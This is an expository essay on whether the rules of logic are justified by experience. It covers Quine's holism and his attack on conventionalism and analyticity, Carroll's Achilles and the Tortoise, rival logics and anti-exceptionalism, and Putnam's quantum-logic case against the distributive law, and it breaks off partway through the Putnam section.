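# Whether the rules of logic are justified by experience

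## What it would mean for experience to justify a rule of logic

The epistemology of logic studies how people know, or at least reasonably believe, that some arguments are valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. Empiricists hold that logic is justified in the same way as physics or biology. On their view, people are right to accept it because it belongs to theories that fit what they observe, and observation could also lead a reasonable person to give up any part of it. The American philosopher W. V. Quine gave the best-known statement of this view in 1951, and his colleague Hilary Putnam applied it to quantum mechanics at the end of the 1960s. Apriorists hold that at least some logical rules need no support from the senses.

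Suppose someone believes that all swans are white, hears that there is a swan behind the boathouse, and concludes that this swan is white. Logicians read "all swans are white" as "everything is such that, if it is a swan, it is white". From this she first infers "if that bird is a swan, it is white" by universal instantiation, which lets us infer from "everything is F" that any particular thing is F. She then adds that the bird is a swan and infers "that bird is white" by modus ponens, which lets us infer "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q".

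Experience clearly bears on the premise that all swans are white. Europeans who had seen only white swans had some reason to believe it, and they lost that reason when Dutch sailors found black swans in Western Australia in 1697. It is much less clear that experience bears on the steps of reasoning from that premise. Nobody responded to the black swans by keeping "all swans are white" and denying that anything followed about the Australian ones. Yet on Quine's view this was an option, though a very bad one. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the "Adoption Problem" and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, use the swans to show how far the view extends. If Quine is right, then "if all swans are white, then this swan is white" gains support from experience just as "all swans are white" does, and enough trouble elsewhere in science could make it reasonable to restrict universal instantiation.

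### Laws, rules, habits and reasons

The question of what entitles someone to draw a conclusion is easily confused with questions about what she believes about logic. A rule of inference is a pattern that licenses passing from premises of a given form to a conclusion. A law is a statement one can believe, such as "if everything is F, then this is F". Martin and Hjortland (2024) point out in *Anti‐Exceptionalism about Logic (Part I)* that a person can have skill with a rule without beliefs about the law, and justified beliefs about a rule without reliable skill in using it. An able mathematician may reason impeccably by disjunctive syllogism (from "P or Q" and "not P", infer "Q") without holding any belief about the corresponding law. A student who learned the pattern in an introductory course may have good reason to believe it is valid and still go wrong with it in a hard case.

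Later medieval philosophers drew a similar distinction between *logica naturalis*, the norms that people follow when they reason, and *logica artificialis*, the rules that the discipline of logic lays down. Martin, in *The Epistemology of Logic*, revives the terms and argues that the two need separate accounts of justification. He thinks that treating them as one would be like reducing our knowledge of the axioms of arithmetic to the ability to count accurately. If he is right, an empiricist might correctly explain how logicians choose their theories without addressing the woman's entitlement. Some of the dispute between empiricists and apriorists is therefore less direct than it looks, because Martin and Hjortland are concerned with belief in laws and theories, while Boghossian and Wright focus mostly on the rules that people use. The two topics are still connected, since anyone who tests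 a theory has to reason to do it.

How the habit of instantiating arose settles very little about whether experience justifies it. Evolution may have built it in, or children may pick it up from the talk around them. Boghossian and Wright grant that an empiricist can accept either account, because the empiricist's claim is about what keeps the habit justified now. Innateness alone doesn't support the apriorist either, because an inborn way of reasoning could still be a bad one.

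Experience can cause a belief without justifying it. Boghossian and Peacocke illustrate this with two cases in the *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the a priori. In the first, a reader works through a written proof of "(if p then q) or (if q then p)", a law of classical logic. Seeing the marks on the page causes her belief, but the proof is what entitles her to it, and her eyesight only gives her access to the proof. In the second, she sees the cellist Yo-Yo Ma across a restaurant, and the visual experience is part of what entitles her to believe that it is him. People may also need a good deal of experience just to acquire the concepts "swan" or "all". Warenski (2009), in *Naturalism, Fallibilism, and the A Priori*, notes that apriorists have generally allowed this and deny only that particular experiences serve as the evidence.

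### A priori, analytic, necessary

A belief or inference is weakly a priori when a person has justification for it without sensory evidence. It is strongly a priori when, in addition, no sensory evidence could refute it. Boghossian and Wright take this distinction from the American philosopher Hartry Field.

Experience could overturn something it never supported, and the swans are an example, which Boghossian and Peacocke give in general form. Observed white swans provide the premise for the generalisation "all swans are white", but the permission to generalise from observed cases to all cases, if anyone has it, seems to come from elsewhere. A single black swan is still enough to defeat the conclusion. Warenski would describe this differently, because she makes immunity to empirical defeat part of what it means to be a priori. On her account, we are fallible because we may misjudge which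 claims are a priori, and an experiment that overturned a claim everyone took to be a priori would overturn the a priori warrant too. The disagreement is partly verbal, since both sides can agree that people were reasonable to believe what they did before the experiment.

Janvid, in *Empirical Indefeasibility and Nonfactuality*, reports that Field holds certain rules to be immune to empirical defeat. But Field seems not to have thought logic wholly secure. Bergström (2012) quotes him as writing in 2008 that "there's no way to completely rule out revising logic" in the face of quantum-mechanical evidence, even if nobody can now conceive how the revision would go.

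The term "analytic" is often used alongside "a priori" but means something different. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori* traces one standard notion of the analytic to Kant, for whom a judgement is analytic when its subject concept contains its predicate concept, as "bachelor" contains "unmarried". Later philosophers spoke of sentences that are true purely because of what their words mean. Quine attacked that idea, and even Boghossian and Peacocke, who do not follow him on the a priori, think he refuted it. Many apriorists now defend epistemic analyticity instead. A statement or inference is epistemically analytic if simply understanding it justifies a person in accepting it. This notion concerns how people may know a truth and leaves open what makes it true.

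A necessary truth is one that could not have been false, which is also different from being a priori. We can know that "if it is raining in Paris, then it is actually raining in Paris" without checking the weather, yet it is not necessary, because "actually" refers to the world as it is. Suppose Paris is dry today. If it had rained there instead, the first half of the sentence would have been true and the second half false. Conversely, chemists had to discover that water is H₂O, although many philosophers, following Saul Kripke, think it could not have been anything else. So an argument that the laws of logic are necessary does not by itself show that anyone knows them a priori.

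A belief can be justified a priori and still be wrong. Mathematicians gave up naive set theory, which allowed a set for every describable property, because Bertrand Russell and others derived contradictions from it by reasoning alone. If a paradox forces a change in logic, that change will also be a revision on a priori grounds, so it will not support the empiricist.

### Two empiricist theses

Quine's position combines two claims. The confirmation thesis is that logical rules are justified only by their part in successful empirical theory. The revision thesis is that people could rationally give up any logical rule on empirical grounds alone. Wright (2021), in *Making Exceptions*, calls these theses Corroboration and Rejection and insists that they are separable.

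The history of geometry shows how someone might hold the revision thesis without the confirmation thesis. Euclid's fifth postulate amounts to the claim that exactly one parallel to a given line runs through any point off that line. For centuries people accepted this largely because they could not picture things otherwise, and Wright treats their visual imagination as a source of a priori support. Physicists after Einstein nevertheless rejected the postulate as a description of physical space. A philosopher could likewise hold that logic has non-empirical support that experience might one day override. The example is imperfect because, as Warenski points out, mathematicians had worked out non-Euclidean geometries well before anyone had evidence that space was non-Euclidean, so some of the grounds for revision were arguably conceptual. She also reports that Carl Friedrich Gauss, in the nineteenth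 century, doubted that the postulate was a priori but thought that observation supported it.

The opposite combination is rarer but not absurd. Take modus ponens. One could hold that its long service in science is the only justification it has, and also that no experiment could ever make it rational to abandon it, because anyone weighing the result would have to use it. There is some strain in this. In the probability calculus, the prior probability of a hypothesis H is a weighted average of its probability given some evidence E and its probability given that E fails:

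P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E).

If evidence E would raise the probability of a hypothesis H, then not-E would lower it, provided that E was neither certain nor impossible beforehand. So an experiment can support a law only if a different result would have weakened it, at least a little. But weakening a law falls well short of giving anyone reason to reject it. The standard probability calculus also assigns every law of classical logic a probability of 1 from the outset, so no evidence can raise or lower it. An empiricist who wants to measure how much experiments support logic therefore needs a different calculus.

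Both theses are about all logical rules, so a single rule with a priori support would refute the confirmation thesis, and a single rule that no experience could make it rational to drop would refute the revision thesis. The apriorist can thus concede many rules to Quine and still refute him. For the same reason, a successful empirical revision of one rule would leave the general question open.

### Kant, Frege, Mill and Carnap

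For Immanuel Kant, writing in the 1780s, pure general logic consists of the rules without which there is no thinking at all, whatever the thinking is about, and none of it is drawn from psychology. Gottlob Frege, the German mathematician who created modern logic in 1879, kept the idea that logical laws bind all thought. Wright explains part of what Frege meant by this: if a logical principle is good at all, it is good for any domain one can think about. So for Frege, a law of logic could not turn out to hold only for medium-sized objects, the way a law of physics might turn out to hold only at low speeds. Kant and Frege did not mean quite the same thing by "logic", however. As MacFarlane observes, Frege's logic goes far beyond Kant's, which was Aristotle's logic of terms with a simple theory of "or" and "if" added. Frege also wrote that logic can justify one of its laws by deriving it from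 another, but that where no derivation is possible, logic cannot justify the law.

John Stuart Mill took the other side in his *System of Logic* (1843). He counted the law that a statement and its denial cannot both be true among our earliest generalisations from experience. He thought we notice that believing and disbelieving are states of mind that exclude each other, and that we notice the same exclusion outside us between light and darkness or sound and silence. In the swan inference, he treated "All swans are white" as a kind of record of the swans already observed and a licence to expect more of the same. On his view, the real inference is from those swans to the new one, and the step from "all" to "this" only consults the record.

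Frege thought that accounts of this kind made a basic mistake, known as psychologism, of treating the laws of logic as laws about how minds work. In 1893 he imagined beings whose thinking contradicted our logical laws. A psychological logician could only record that their laws differ from ours. Frege wanted to ask who was right, and he thought the question made sense because being true differs from being taken to be true. His main target in that passage was a contemporary, Benno Erdmann, but the objection also applies to Mill to the extent that he rested a law of logic on facts about belief. It does not apply to what Mill said about light and darkness, where the problem is that it is hard to say what an observed exception would have been like.

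In 1934 Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of scientifically minded philosophers, tried to make the question less contentious. Under his principle of tolerance, anyone may adopt any logic as long as they state its rules clearly. Choosing a logic is choosing a language, so two people who adopt different rules for "or" do not contradict each other, and the choice between their languages is a practical matter of convenience. The logical laws of each language are analytic in that language. Carnap even allowed that scientists might change their logical rules when predictions failed, which brings him near the revision thesis. But he would have said that these scientists had changed their language, and that experience had not refuted their old rules.

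### Rival logics and anti-exceptionalism

Classical logic is the standard textbook logic that descends from Frege, in which every statement is either true or false and never both. Non-classical logics reject or restrict some classical rule. Martin describes the last sixty years as a time of proliferation for them, and the main families are these:

- Intuitionistic logic does without excluded middle, the law that "P or not P" holds for any statement P.
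- Many-valued logics add at least one further status, such as "indeterminate", to true and false.
- Quantum logic drops the distributive law, on which "P and (Q or R)" is equivalent to "(P and Q) or (P and R)".
- Paraconsistent logics reject explosion, the classical rule that a contradiction implies every statement, and usually disjunctive syllogism with it.
- Free logics restrict universal instantiation to names that stand for something that exists.
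- Substructural logics limit how premises may combine, for example by forbidding the use of one premise twice.

Quantum logic is the only one of these logics that arose from results in physics. The others arose from worries about mathematical proof, vagueness, empty names or paradox, and a philosopher can take any of them seriously without being an empiricist.

Anti-exceptionalism about logic, the label that now dominates the discussion, is the view that logic does not differ in kind from the sciences in how its theories are justified and revised. Ole Hjortland's much-quoted 2017 formulation begins "Logic isn't special" and presents logic as continuous with science in both theory and method. In *Anti-exceptionalism about logic as tradition rejection* (2022), he and Ben Martin argued that continuity was too imprecise to define the position. They proposed to define it by which of logic's traditional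 features its adherents reject, such as that its laws are necessary and analytic, or that we know them a priori and without inference. This definition covers a cluster of views. On a metaphysical version, logical laws describe very general facts about the world, while on an epistemological version, logicians choose their theories much as scientists do. One can hold either view without the other.

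Marcus Rossberg and Stewart Shapiro doubt that the label is useful. *Anti-exceptionalism about logic* (Ferrari, Martin and Fogliani Sforza 2023) reports that they find the continuity thesis so vague that some of its tenets fit Frege and Carnap, two supposed models of the opposing view. Their complaint has force against the slogan, but less against the narrower epistemological claim. Martin and Hjortland divide that claim into one about method (logicians weigh theories as scientists do) and one about evidence (the data they weigh are those of the sciences). Quine accepted both, while several recent anti-exceptionalists accept only the claim about method. Wright names Stephen Read as an anti-exceptionalist who does not share Quine's empiricism. According to Ferrari and colleagues, Stephen Biggs and Jessica Wilson go further and argue that choosing the theory that best accounts for the data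 is itself an a priori method, so a logic chosen this way is a priori whenever its data are.

The dissertation *Revising Logic* (2003) defends an empiricist conception of logic while granting that logic is probably a priori in Field's sense. It argues that evidence can be a reason to change a basic rule without counting against it. People might revise their logic because doing so lets them keep more of what they have observed.

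## Quine's argument that logical laws answer to experience

Most empiricists of the 1930s held that logic is true by convention, not because experience supports it. On their account, people decide how to use "if", "not" and "every", and the laws of logic record those decisions. They could therefore hold that all knowledge of the world comes through the senses and still exempt logic, because they did not count logic as knowledge of the world. Quine began developing his own view by attacking this position, using a puzzle that Lewis Carroll had published in 1895.

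### Achilles and the Tortoise

Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the two old racing rivals discuss a step from the first proposition of Euclid:

- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not yet the hypothetical statement C, that if A and B are true then Z must be true. He challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant C, and he does once Achilles has written it in his notebook. But the argument now has three premises, and the Tortoise observes that someone might accept all three and still not see that Z must be true if they are. So Achilles has him grant D, that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true. The same thing happens with E. When the narrator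 returns some months later, Achilles has a thousand and one steps in the notebook, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

The Tortoise grants every premise Achilles offers him but never draws a conclusion from them. Achilles keeps adding statements to supply the missing inference, and the Tortoise can decline to infer anything from those too. Philosophers have drawn several morals from the story, though Carroll himself didn't state one. The safest is that nobody can replace all their rules of inference with premises, because someone who follows no rules can't use premises to reach a conclusion.

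### Logic by stipulation

Quine (1936), in *Truth by Convention*, argued that definitions cannot make logic true, because a definition only allows an existing truth to be restated in other words. If a mountain is more than five thousand metres high, then, since "kilometre" is short for "thousand metres", it is also more than five kilometres high, but the definition did not make the mountain high. For logic to be true by convention, someone would have to stipulate outright that certain sentences are true. Quine imagined removing all meaning from "if", "not" and the other basic logical words, then giving them meaning again by declaring which of the sentences containing them are true. Anyone who disputed one of these truths would be using the words differently.

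Nobody could go through the truths of logic one at a time, because there are infinitely many of them, so the declarations have to be general. For "if" (→) and "not" (¬), Quine adapted three from a system of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz:

- Convention I: every statement of the form (p → q) → ((q → r) → (p → r)) is true.
- Convention II: whenever p and p → q are both true, q is true.
- Convention III: every statement of the form p → (¬p → q), or of the form (¬p → p) → p, is true.

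He showed how these yield "if time is money, then time is money". With M for "time is money", the derivation runs:

1. M → (¬M → M), by convention III.
2. (¬M → M) → M, by convention III.
3. (M → (¬M → M)) → (((¬M → M) → M) → (M → M)), by convention I.
4. ((¬M → M) → M) → (M → M), by convention II from lines 1 and 3.
5. M → M, by convention II from lines 2 and 4.

The trouble appears at line 4, where we have to apply convention II, a general statement about all sentences, to these particular ones. Universal instantiation gives us "if lines 1 and 3 are true, and are related in the right way, then line 4 is true". Lines 1 and 3 are true and are related in the right way, so we conclude that line 4 is true. But that last step is modus ponens, the very rule that convention II was meant to establish. If we use convention II to justify that step, we have to apply it to a particular case again, which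 requires modus ponens again. Quine cites Carroll here and sums up the difficulty by saying that "logic is needed for inferring logic from the conventions". He adds that the problem also arises for meaning, because to tell anyone what the conventions are, we have to use "if" and "every", which are supposed to mean nothing until the conventions are in force.

A conventionalist can reply that people adopt the conventions in their behaviour first and put them into words later, much as children speak grammatically before they read a grammar. Quine agreed that this fits what people do, but he could no longer tell what the word "convention" added to the fact that people firmly accept certain sentences, and he feared that it would become "an idle label". *Revisiting Quine on Truth by Convention* defends the implicit version against this objection, and Gómez-Torrente (2020), in *Sobre el regreso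 de Carroll, el convencionalismo y los fundamentos*, argues that one genuine variety of conventionalism escapes the regress. The regress therefore rules out explicit stipulation, but Quine's only objection to implicit convention was the weaker one that it explains nothing.

Another argument in the 1936 paper gets less attention, though it is closer to Quine's later view. Quine argued that stipulation works just as well outside logic. We could declare it true by convention that nothing is later than itself, then do the same for the rest of physics, withdrawing any declaration that observations went against. All of science could be conventional in that sense, so the possibility of stipulating logic does not set it apart. At this stage Quine still saw a difference in how firmly people hold on to logic. He counted the truths of logic and mathematics among the statements that "we will not surrender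 at all". Frost-Arnold (2011), who traces the path from this paper to Quine's later one, therefore does not regard the 1936 paper as a radical break with Carnap.

### The attack on analyticity

Quine (1951) argues in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that even logical laws answer to experience. He spends four of the paper's six sections on the idea that some statements are analytic, meaning true by virtue of their meanings alone. Some of these are logical truths, such as "No unmarried man is married", which stays true however we reinterpret "man" and "married", as long as "no", "un-" and the other logical words keep their meanings. Others, such as "No bachelor is married", become logical truths when we replace a word with a synonym, in this case "bachelor" with "unmarried man". To say what analytic statements have in common, then, we need to know what makes two expressions synonyms.

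Quine considers several ways to explain synonymy and analyticity. Dictionary definitions presuppose synonymy because they report which expressions people already use as synonyms. Another proposal counts two expressions as synonyms if swapping them never turns a truth into a falsehood. In a simple language, this test could wrongly count "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" as synonyms, since they may well apply to exactly the same animals. Adding the word "necessarily" to the language would distinguish them, because creatures with hearts necessarily have hearts but do not necessarily have kidneys. But "necessarily", in the sense this test needs, just means "it is analytic that". Carnap's artificial languages have semantical rules that specify which of their sentences are analytic, but Quine replies that such a rule identifies the sentences that get the label without explaining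 what the label means.

Very little of this bears on logic. Quine himself says the major difficulty lies with sentences like the one about bachelors, not with the logical truths. His account of logical truth identifies a class of sentences but doesn't explain why anyone should believe them. An apriorist could agree with nearly all of these four sections and still think that people can see that "no unmarried man is married" is true just by thinking about it.

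Quine challenges logic only when he turns to evidence. He considers one last defense of analyticity, which defines an analytic statement as one that every possible experience confirms. This definition makes sense only if experiences can confirm or disconfirm each statement on its own, which he denies. He argues that our statements about the world face "the tribunal of sense experience" as a group. This view is called holism, and when he reprinted the paper he credited the French physicist Pierre Duhem with arguing for it well. Duhem was writing about physics, but Quine extended the idea to everything people believe, including mathematics and logic.

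### A failed prediction

Suppose a physicist accepts the theory that every copper rod gets longer when heated. She infers by universal instantiation that if the rod on her bench is copper and she heats it, it will get longer. She heats the rod, which she takes to be copper, and infers by modus ponens that it has got longer. But the gauge shows no change, so she now has reason to believe both that the rod has got longer and that it hasn't.

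Wright lists what a holist may suspect in such a case. Applied to the rod, his list comes to this:

- The theory may be false, because some copper rods don't lengthen.
- The evidence may not show what she thinks it shows. The rod could be an alloy, or the gauge could be stuck.
- The evidence itself may be unsound, for instance if she misremembers the first reading or is hallucinating.
- The logic she used to get from the theory to the prediction may be wrong.
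- The prediction may not follow from the theory even in that logic, because she slipped somewhere in the derivation.

She could blame the logic in several ways. She could restrict universal instantiation, so that "every copper rod lengthens" no longer implies anything about this rod. She could give up modus ponens, and still believe the theory, the conditional and the fact that the rod is hot without concluding that it has lengthened. She could even accept that the rod both has and hasn't lengthened, provided her logic didn't let this contradiction imply everything else. Any of these would remove the conflict, but all of them would be ridiculous, and a theory that allows them should explain why they are.

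Quine's explanation is that revising a logical law would require too many other changes. Nearly every prediction in science relies on universal instantiation, so a physicist who restricted it to accommodate one rod would have to go back over all of them, whereas if she decided that the rod was an alloy, she would have to correct a label. He thinks people naturally prefer to disturb their beliefs as little as possible, which is why they revise beliefs about brick houses on Elm Street much more readily than beliefs about logic. Gila Sher sees a deep tension in this model, because it leaves everything open to revision but also fixes logic permanently at its centre. But by calling a statement central, Quine meant only that people rarely associate it with any particular observation, and that habit could change.

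Quine concluded that "no statement is immune to revision". His example was a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by dropping the law of excluded middle. He was probably thinking of the three-valued logic that Hans Reichenbach put forward in 1944. Quine asked how this change could differ in principle from the one by which Kepler superseded Ptolemy.

Holism implies that at least one of the things the physicist relied on is mistaken, but not that every one of them could be. A bookkeeper whose two columns disagree knows that something has gone wrong, but she need not suspect the multiplication table. Apriorists think logic has the same status as the multiplication table. To rule that out, Quine needs the further claim that logic has no support except what it gets from the success of the whole system, which is very nearly the confirmation thesis itself. His attack on analyticity was meant to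 remove the other source of support that empiricists of the time believed in. It doesn't rule out support from rational insight, which the paper hardly discusses, or from epistemic analyticity, which nobody had yet formulated.

"Two Dogmas of Empiricism" is also hard to reconcile with Carroll's story of the Tortoise. The paper treats logical laws as "simply certain further statements of the system", yet these laws also determine which other statements we should revise when we revise one. Carroll's story shows that a statement connects other statements only for someone who already infers. If the physicist gives up her belief in modus ponens but goes on reasoning as before, the conflict with the gauge remains. Wright raises the possibility that a practice of inferring is not the sort of thing that can conflict with data. Quine could answer that a change of logic would have to include a change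 in the practice, but he would then need to explain how revising a logical law changes the practice.

### Changing the subject

In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), Quine repeated that logic is in principle as open to revision as quantum mechanics. He also argued there that people who reject a classical law do not contradict it. Bryant's *Resolving Quine's Conflict* examines how the two claims fit together.

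Suppose somebody uses "and" according to all the laws that the rest of us follow for "or", and the other way round. He has swapped two words without discovering anything about conjunction. Quine saw no hidden essence of conjunction, beyond the sounds and the laws people use them by, that he could be mistaken about. Quine took the same view of logicians who accept some statements of the form "P and not P" and deny that these imply everything. He thought their "not" was no longer recognisable as negation, so that when such a logician "tries to deny the doctrine he only changes the subject".

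This fits Quine's account of translation. If a field linguist finds that a community accepts sentences of the form "q ka bu q", which her dictionary translates as "p and not p", she has excellent grounds for changing the dictionary. A good translator should "save the obvious", and Quine held that every law of classical logic is either obvious or reachable from obvious truths by obvious steps. He meant "obvious" only in the sense that nearly everyone will assent without hesitating. Even in that sense, the claim is doubtful, and Bryant quotes the logician Graham Priest calling it "mind-numbingly false".

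*Analyticity, Undeniability, and Truth* notes that the 1970 position struck many of Quine's readers as backsliding. He had once denied that any statement is true purely because of what it means, and now he seemed to hold that nobody could reject a law of logic without changing what the words meant. Susan Haack pointed out that if every apparent conflict between logics is a mistranslation, classical logic has no genuine rivals, and so there is nothing to revise it to.

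Bryant thinks Quine can escape this. Quine allowed that someone who gives up "P or not P" is giving up classical negation, or classical "or", or both, but added that "he may have his reasons", so it can be rational to change the subject. Rival logics then compete as alternatives, even though they don't contradict each other, and we choose between them by what Quine called the maxim of minimum mutilation, along with simplicity, convenience and familiarity. He thought classical logic was well ahead on all of these, and intuitionistic logic seemed to him less simple, convenient and familiar, and even less beautiful. But that is a judgement about how things stood in 1970, and it could change.

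According to Bryant, the principle about translation implies that I can revise my own logic in private but can never persuade anyone else to adopt it, because everyone who hears my new logic ought to translate it back into the old one. This probably makes Quine stricter than he was. He defended the principle by saying that, beyond a certain point, bad translation is more likely than silliness in the speaker. If an intuitionist has published her axioms, explained what she would count as establishing "P or Q", and rejected every classical translation offered to her, bad translation is the less likely explanation.

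If the reformer changes the subject, as Quine says, then the old law, in its old sense, has not turned out to be false. People have merely stopped using it. Carnap would have been happy with this description, and an apriorist can be too. She can say that we still know a priori that classical "or" and "not" obey excluded middle, even if physicists now find other terms more useful. The revision thesis then survives only as a claim about which words people may reasonably use. Quine would have replied that we can't sort changes in science so neatly into new meanings and new beliefs. After Einstein, people both used "simultaneous" differently and believed different things about simultaneity, and it is hard to say how much of the change was in meaning and how much in belief. That seems right, but if nobody can draw the line between the two, Quine can't use it to show that the reformer has *only*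 changed the subject.

### Shared meanings and changed minds

Timothy Williamson, in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), denies that doubting a logical law has to change the subject. A logician might doubt excluded middle because of borderline cases, such as a man who is neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. She learned "or" and "not" from the same people as everyone else and almost always uses them as others do, and her colleagues understand her defense of her doubts well enough to object. Williamson thinks this is enough for her to mean what they mean by those words. On his account, people share a meaning by taking part in a common practice, and someone who departs from it at one point can make up for this by conforming at many others. She and her classical colleagues therefore really disagree about whether every statement of the form "P or not P" is true, and at least one side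 is wrong.

Williamson's argument is convincing for the woman with doubts about baldness, but much less so for the man who has swapped "and" and "or", because a simple translation would bring his usage entirely into line with ours. Many actual disputes fall between these two cases. If Williamson is right about most of them, the revision thesis has content again, because the two sides are disputing a single law. But his argument leaves open whether sensory evidence could settle the dispute.

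David Chalmers, in a 2011 paper on *Two Dogmas*, accepts that people might come to reject any sentence whatever. He wants a test for whether they have changed their minds or changed their concepts, a distinction that H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson had pressed against Quine in 1956 without saying exactly how to draw it. Chalmers uses a standard principle about how probabilities should change. When a rational person learns E and nothing else, her new confidence in a statement S ought to match the confidence she already had in S on the supposition that E was true:

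new P(S) = old P(S given E).

If a European in 1600 had supposed that sailors would bring home black swans, she would have had little confidence in "all swans are white". Her successors gave up the sentence when black swans were found, as she would have expected, so their concept of a swan could have stayed the same. The case would be different if the tax office began to classify long-separated husbands as bachelors and, after some years, people found it natural to say that some bachelors are married. Beforehand, they would have said that no decision of the tax office could make a married man a bachelor. Their later verdict would conflict with their earlier one, so either they would have been irrational or "bachelor" would now express a different concept.

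Chalmers's test lets Quine's opponents grant that every sentence is revisable and still keep a distinction between meaning and belief. The test is less helpful for logic, because the standard probability calculus assigns every classical law a probability of 1. Anyone who later rejects one of these laws must therefore count as irrational or as having changed the meaning of its words, and a defender of Quine has no reason to accept a verdict reached this way. We could use a calculus based on a weaker logic, but the result would then depend on which logic we chose.

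### Obviousness, necessity and scope

Wright collects three older objections to Quine and concedes that empiricists have the same general answer to each, which is that the objection assumes the picture of logic they want to replace. Their more specific answers vary in quality.

Basic laws seem obvious as soon as we consider them, before we know anything about their record in science. Someone who meets the rule that lets us infer "P or Q" from "P" for the first time sees, after a moment's reflection, that it can't go wrong. Wright thinks Quine must say that this has nothing to do with whether she knows the rule is valid, which is a very odd thing to say. An empiricist will answer that the rule feels obvious because people have reasoned this way all their lives, and that naive set theory also seemed obvious until Russell found the contradiction in it. Familiarity may well explain the feeling,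 but it doesn't explain what justifies her, unless the empiricist adds that she benefits from the rule's success in science without knowing about it. That justification would be very different from the one she would give, which is that "P or Q" can't be false if "P" is true.

We also use logic to think about situations in which the laws of physics fail. A physicist can ask what would happen if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square, and find that the planets would not keep to stable orbits. To do this, she sets aside Newton's law but keeps modus ponens. If both are just well-supported parts of science, it is puzzling that she treats them so differently. Quine traced the apparent necessity of logic to the maxim of minimum mutilation. He thought we keep logic in our suppositions because we are so unwilling to give it up anywhere. That seems to describe the habit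 more than defend it. Wright suggests on the empiricist's behalf that nobody could reason about imaginary cases at all without treating some principles as fixed. But he notes that this leads towards a kind of conventionalism, which is an odd position for a follower of Quine to hold. An empiricist might also point out that logicians do ask what would follow if excluded middle failed, and find that many familiar proofs in mathematics no longer work. Usually, though, they are studying what a weaker set of rules can prove, which doesn't require imagining a situation in which the law is false.

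The objection from scope starts from Frege's view that logical laws hold without restriction. If logic is like physics, we should be ready to find that some of its laws hold only under certain conditions. On Wright's reading, Putnam's proposal to suspend the distributive law for quantum phenomena suggests that a logic might be valid only locally. Quine thought logic was completely general because every science uses its vocabulary, and he could say that this makes logic broader than physics but not different in kind. An empiricist who takes Putnam's example seriously can go further and say that we should drop the distributive law everywhere but still use it as a reliable shortcut for everyday objects. That is a better reply than accepting one logic for particles and another for everyday objects, since physicists constantly argue from premises about the pointer on a dial to conclusions about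 the particle that moved it, and they would need to know which logic such an argument has to obey.

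## The distributive law and quantum mechanics: Putnam's proposal

Putnam's case against the distributive law rests on mathematics that Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann published in 1936. They studied the logical structure of statements in quantum mechanics and found that the law fails for them if "and" and "or" stand for certain natural operations in the theory. Geoffrey Hellman (1980), in *Quantum Logic and Meaning*, describes two opposed views of this result. On one view, "quantum logic" is a misleading name for some interesting algebra, and it doesn't refute any law of classical logic. On the other, quantum logic conflicts with classical logic and is the right logic for describing the quantum world. Putnam defended the second view from 1968 until some time before the mid-1990s.

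### An electron's spin

In classical physics, the state of a particle is a point in a space of possible positions and momenta, and a statement about the particle corresponds to the set of points at which it is true. "P and Q" corresponds to the overlap of two sets, and "P or Q" to their union, the set of points in at least one of them. Overlaps and unions obey the distributive law, so "P and (Q or R)" is true at the same points as "(P and Q) or (P and R)".

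In quantum mechanics, the state of a system is a vector of length 1 in what mathematicians call a Hilbert space. Adding two states and rescaling the result gives another possible state, a superposition of the first two. Bacciagaluppi (2013), in *Is logic empirical?*, introduces the logic by way of tests. He takes a statement about a system to mean that the system is certain to pass a particular test. The states that are certain to pass a test form a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin, so each statement corresponds to a subspace. The connectives then work like this:

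- "P and Q" corresponds to the intersection of the two subspaces.
- "P or Q" corresponds to their span, which is the smallest subspace containing both. It includes every sum of a vector from one and a vector from the other.
- "Not P" corresponds to everything perpendicular to P.

The span is the surprising choice, since the union of two lines contains only the lines themselves and not their superpositions. But if the states on both lines are certain to pass a test, so is every superposition of them. The states certain to pass a test can therefore never be exactly those on the two lines.

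An electron has a property called spin, and when physicists measure it along any direction, they always get either "up" or "down". We can write the electron's spin state as a pair of numbers, with (1, 0) for up along the vertical direction z and (0, 1) for down along z. Three statements are enough to break the law:

- P, "the spin is up along z", is the line through (1, 0).
- Q, "the spin is up along x", is the line through (1, 1)/√2.
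- R, "the spin is down along x", is the line through (1, −1)/√2.

Take "P and (Q or R)" first. Every pair (a, b) is a sum of a vector on Q's line and a vector on R's line, because

(a, b) = ½(a + b)(1, 1) + ½(a − b)(1, −1).

So "Q or R" corresponds to the whole plane and is true of every electron. The intersection of P with the whole plane is P, so "P and (Q or R)" is true of any electron whose spin is up along z.

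The second formula is "(P and Q) or (P and R)". The lines for P and Q cross only at the origin, which has length 0 and is therefore not a possible state. The same is true of P and R, so neither "P and Q" nor "P and R" is true of any electron. The span of the origin with itself is still only the origin, so the whole formula is false even for the electron that makes the first formula true.

Only one direction of the distributive law fails in quantum logic, since anything that makes "(P and Q) or (P and R)" true still makes "P and (Q or R)" true. Excluded middle also survives, because a subspace and everything perpendicular to it together span the whole space. Quantum logic gives up the principle that a true "or" statement has at least one true part. If we measure the spin along x of an electron that is up along z, it has a chance of (1/√2)², or one half, of coming out up (Q), and the same chance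 of coming out down (R). "Q or R" is true of this electron, but neither Q nor R is, because neither result is certain.

### The geometry of logic

In two papers of 1965, Putnam complained that no satisfactory interpretation of quantum mechanics existed. His main worry was the measurement problem. In the textbook theory, a system's state changes smoothly until somebody measures it, when it jumps at random, but nothing in the theory explains why a measurement should differ from any other physical interaction. He disliked the Copenhagen interpretation, associated with Niels Bohr, because it seemed to imply that particles have positions only when someone measures them. He also disliked hidden-variable theories, which add facts about a system that its quantum state leaves out. Maudlin (2018), in *The Labyrinth of Quantum Theory*, points out that neither paper raises any question about logic. Putnam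 got the idea of revising logic from the physicist David Finkelstein, and in 1968 he argued that dropping the distributive law would remove the difficulties.

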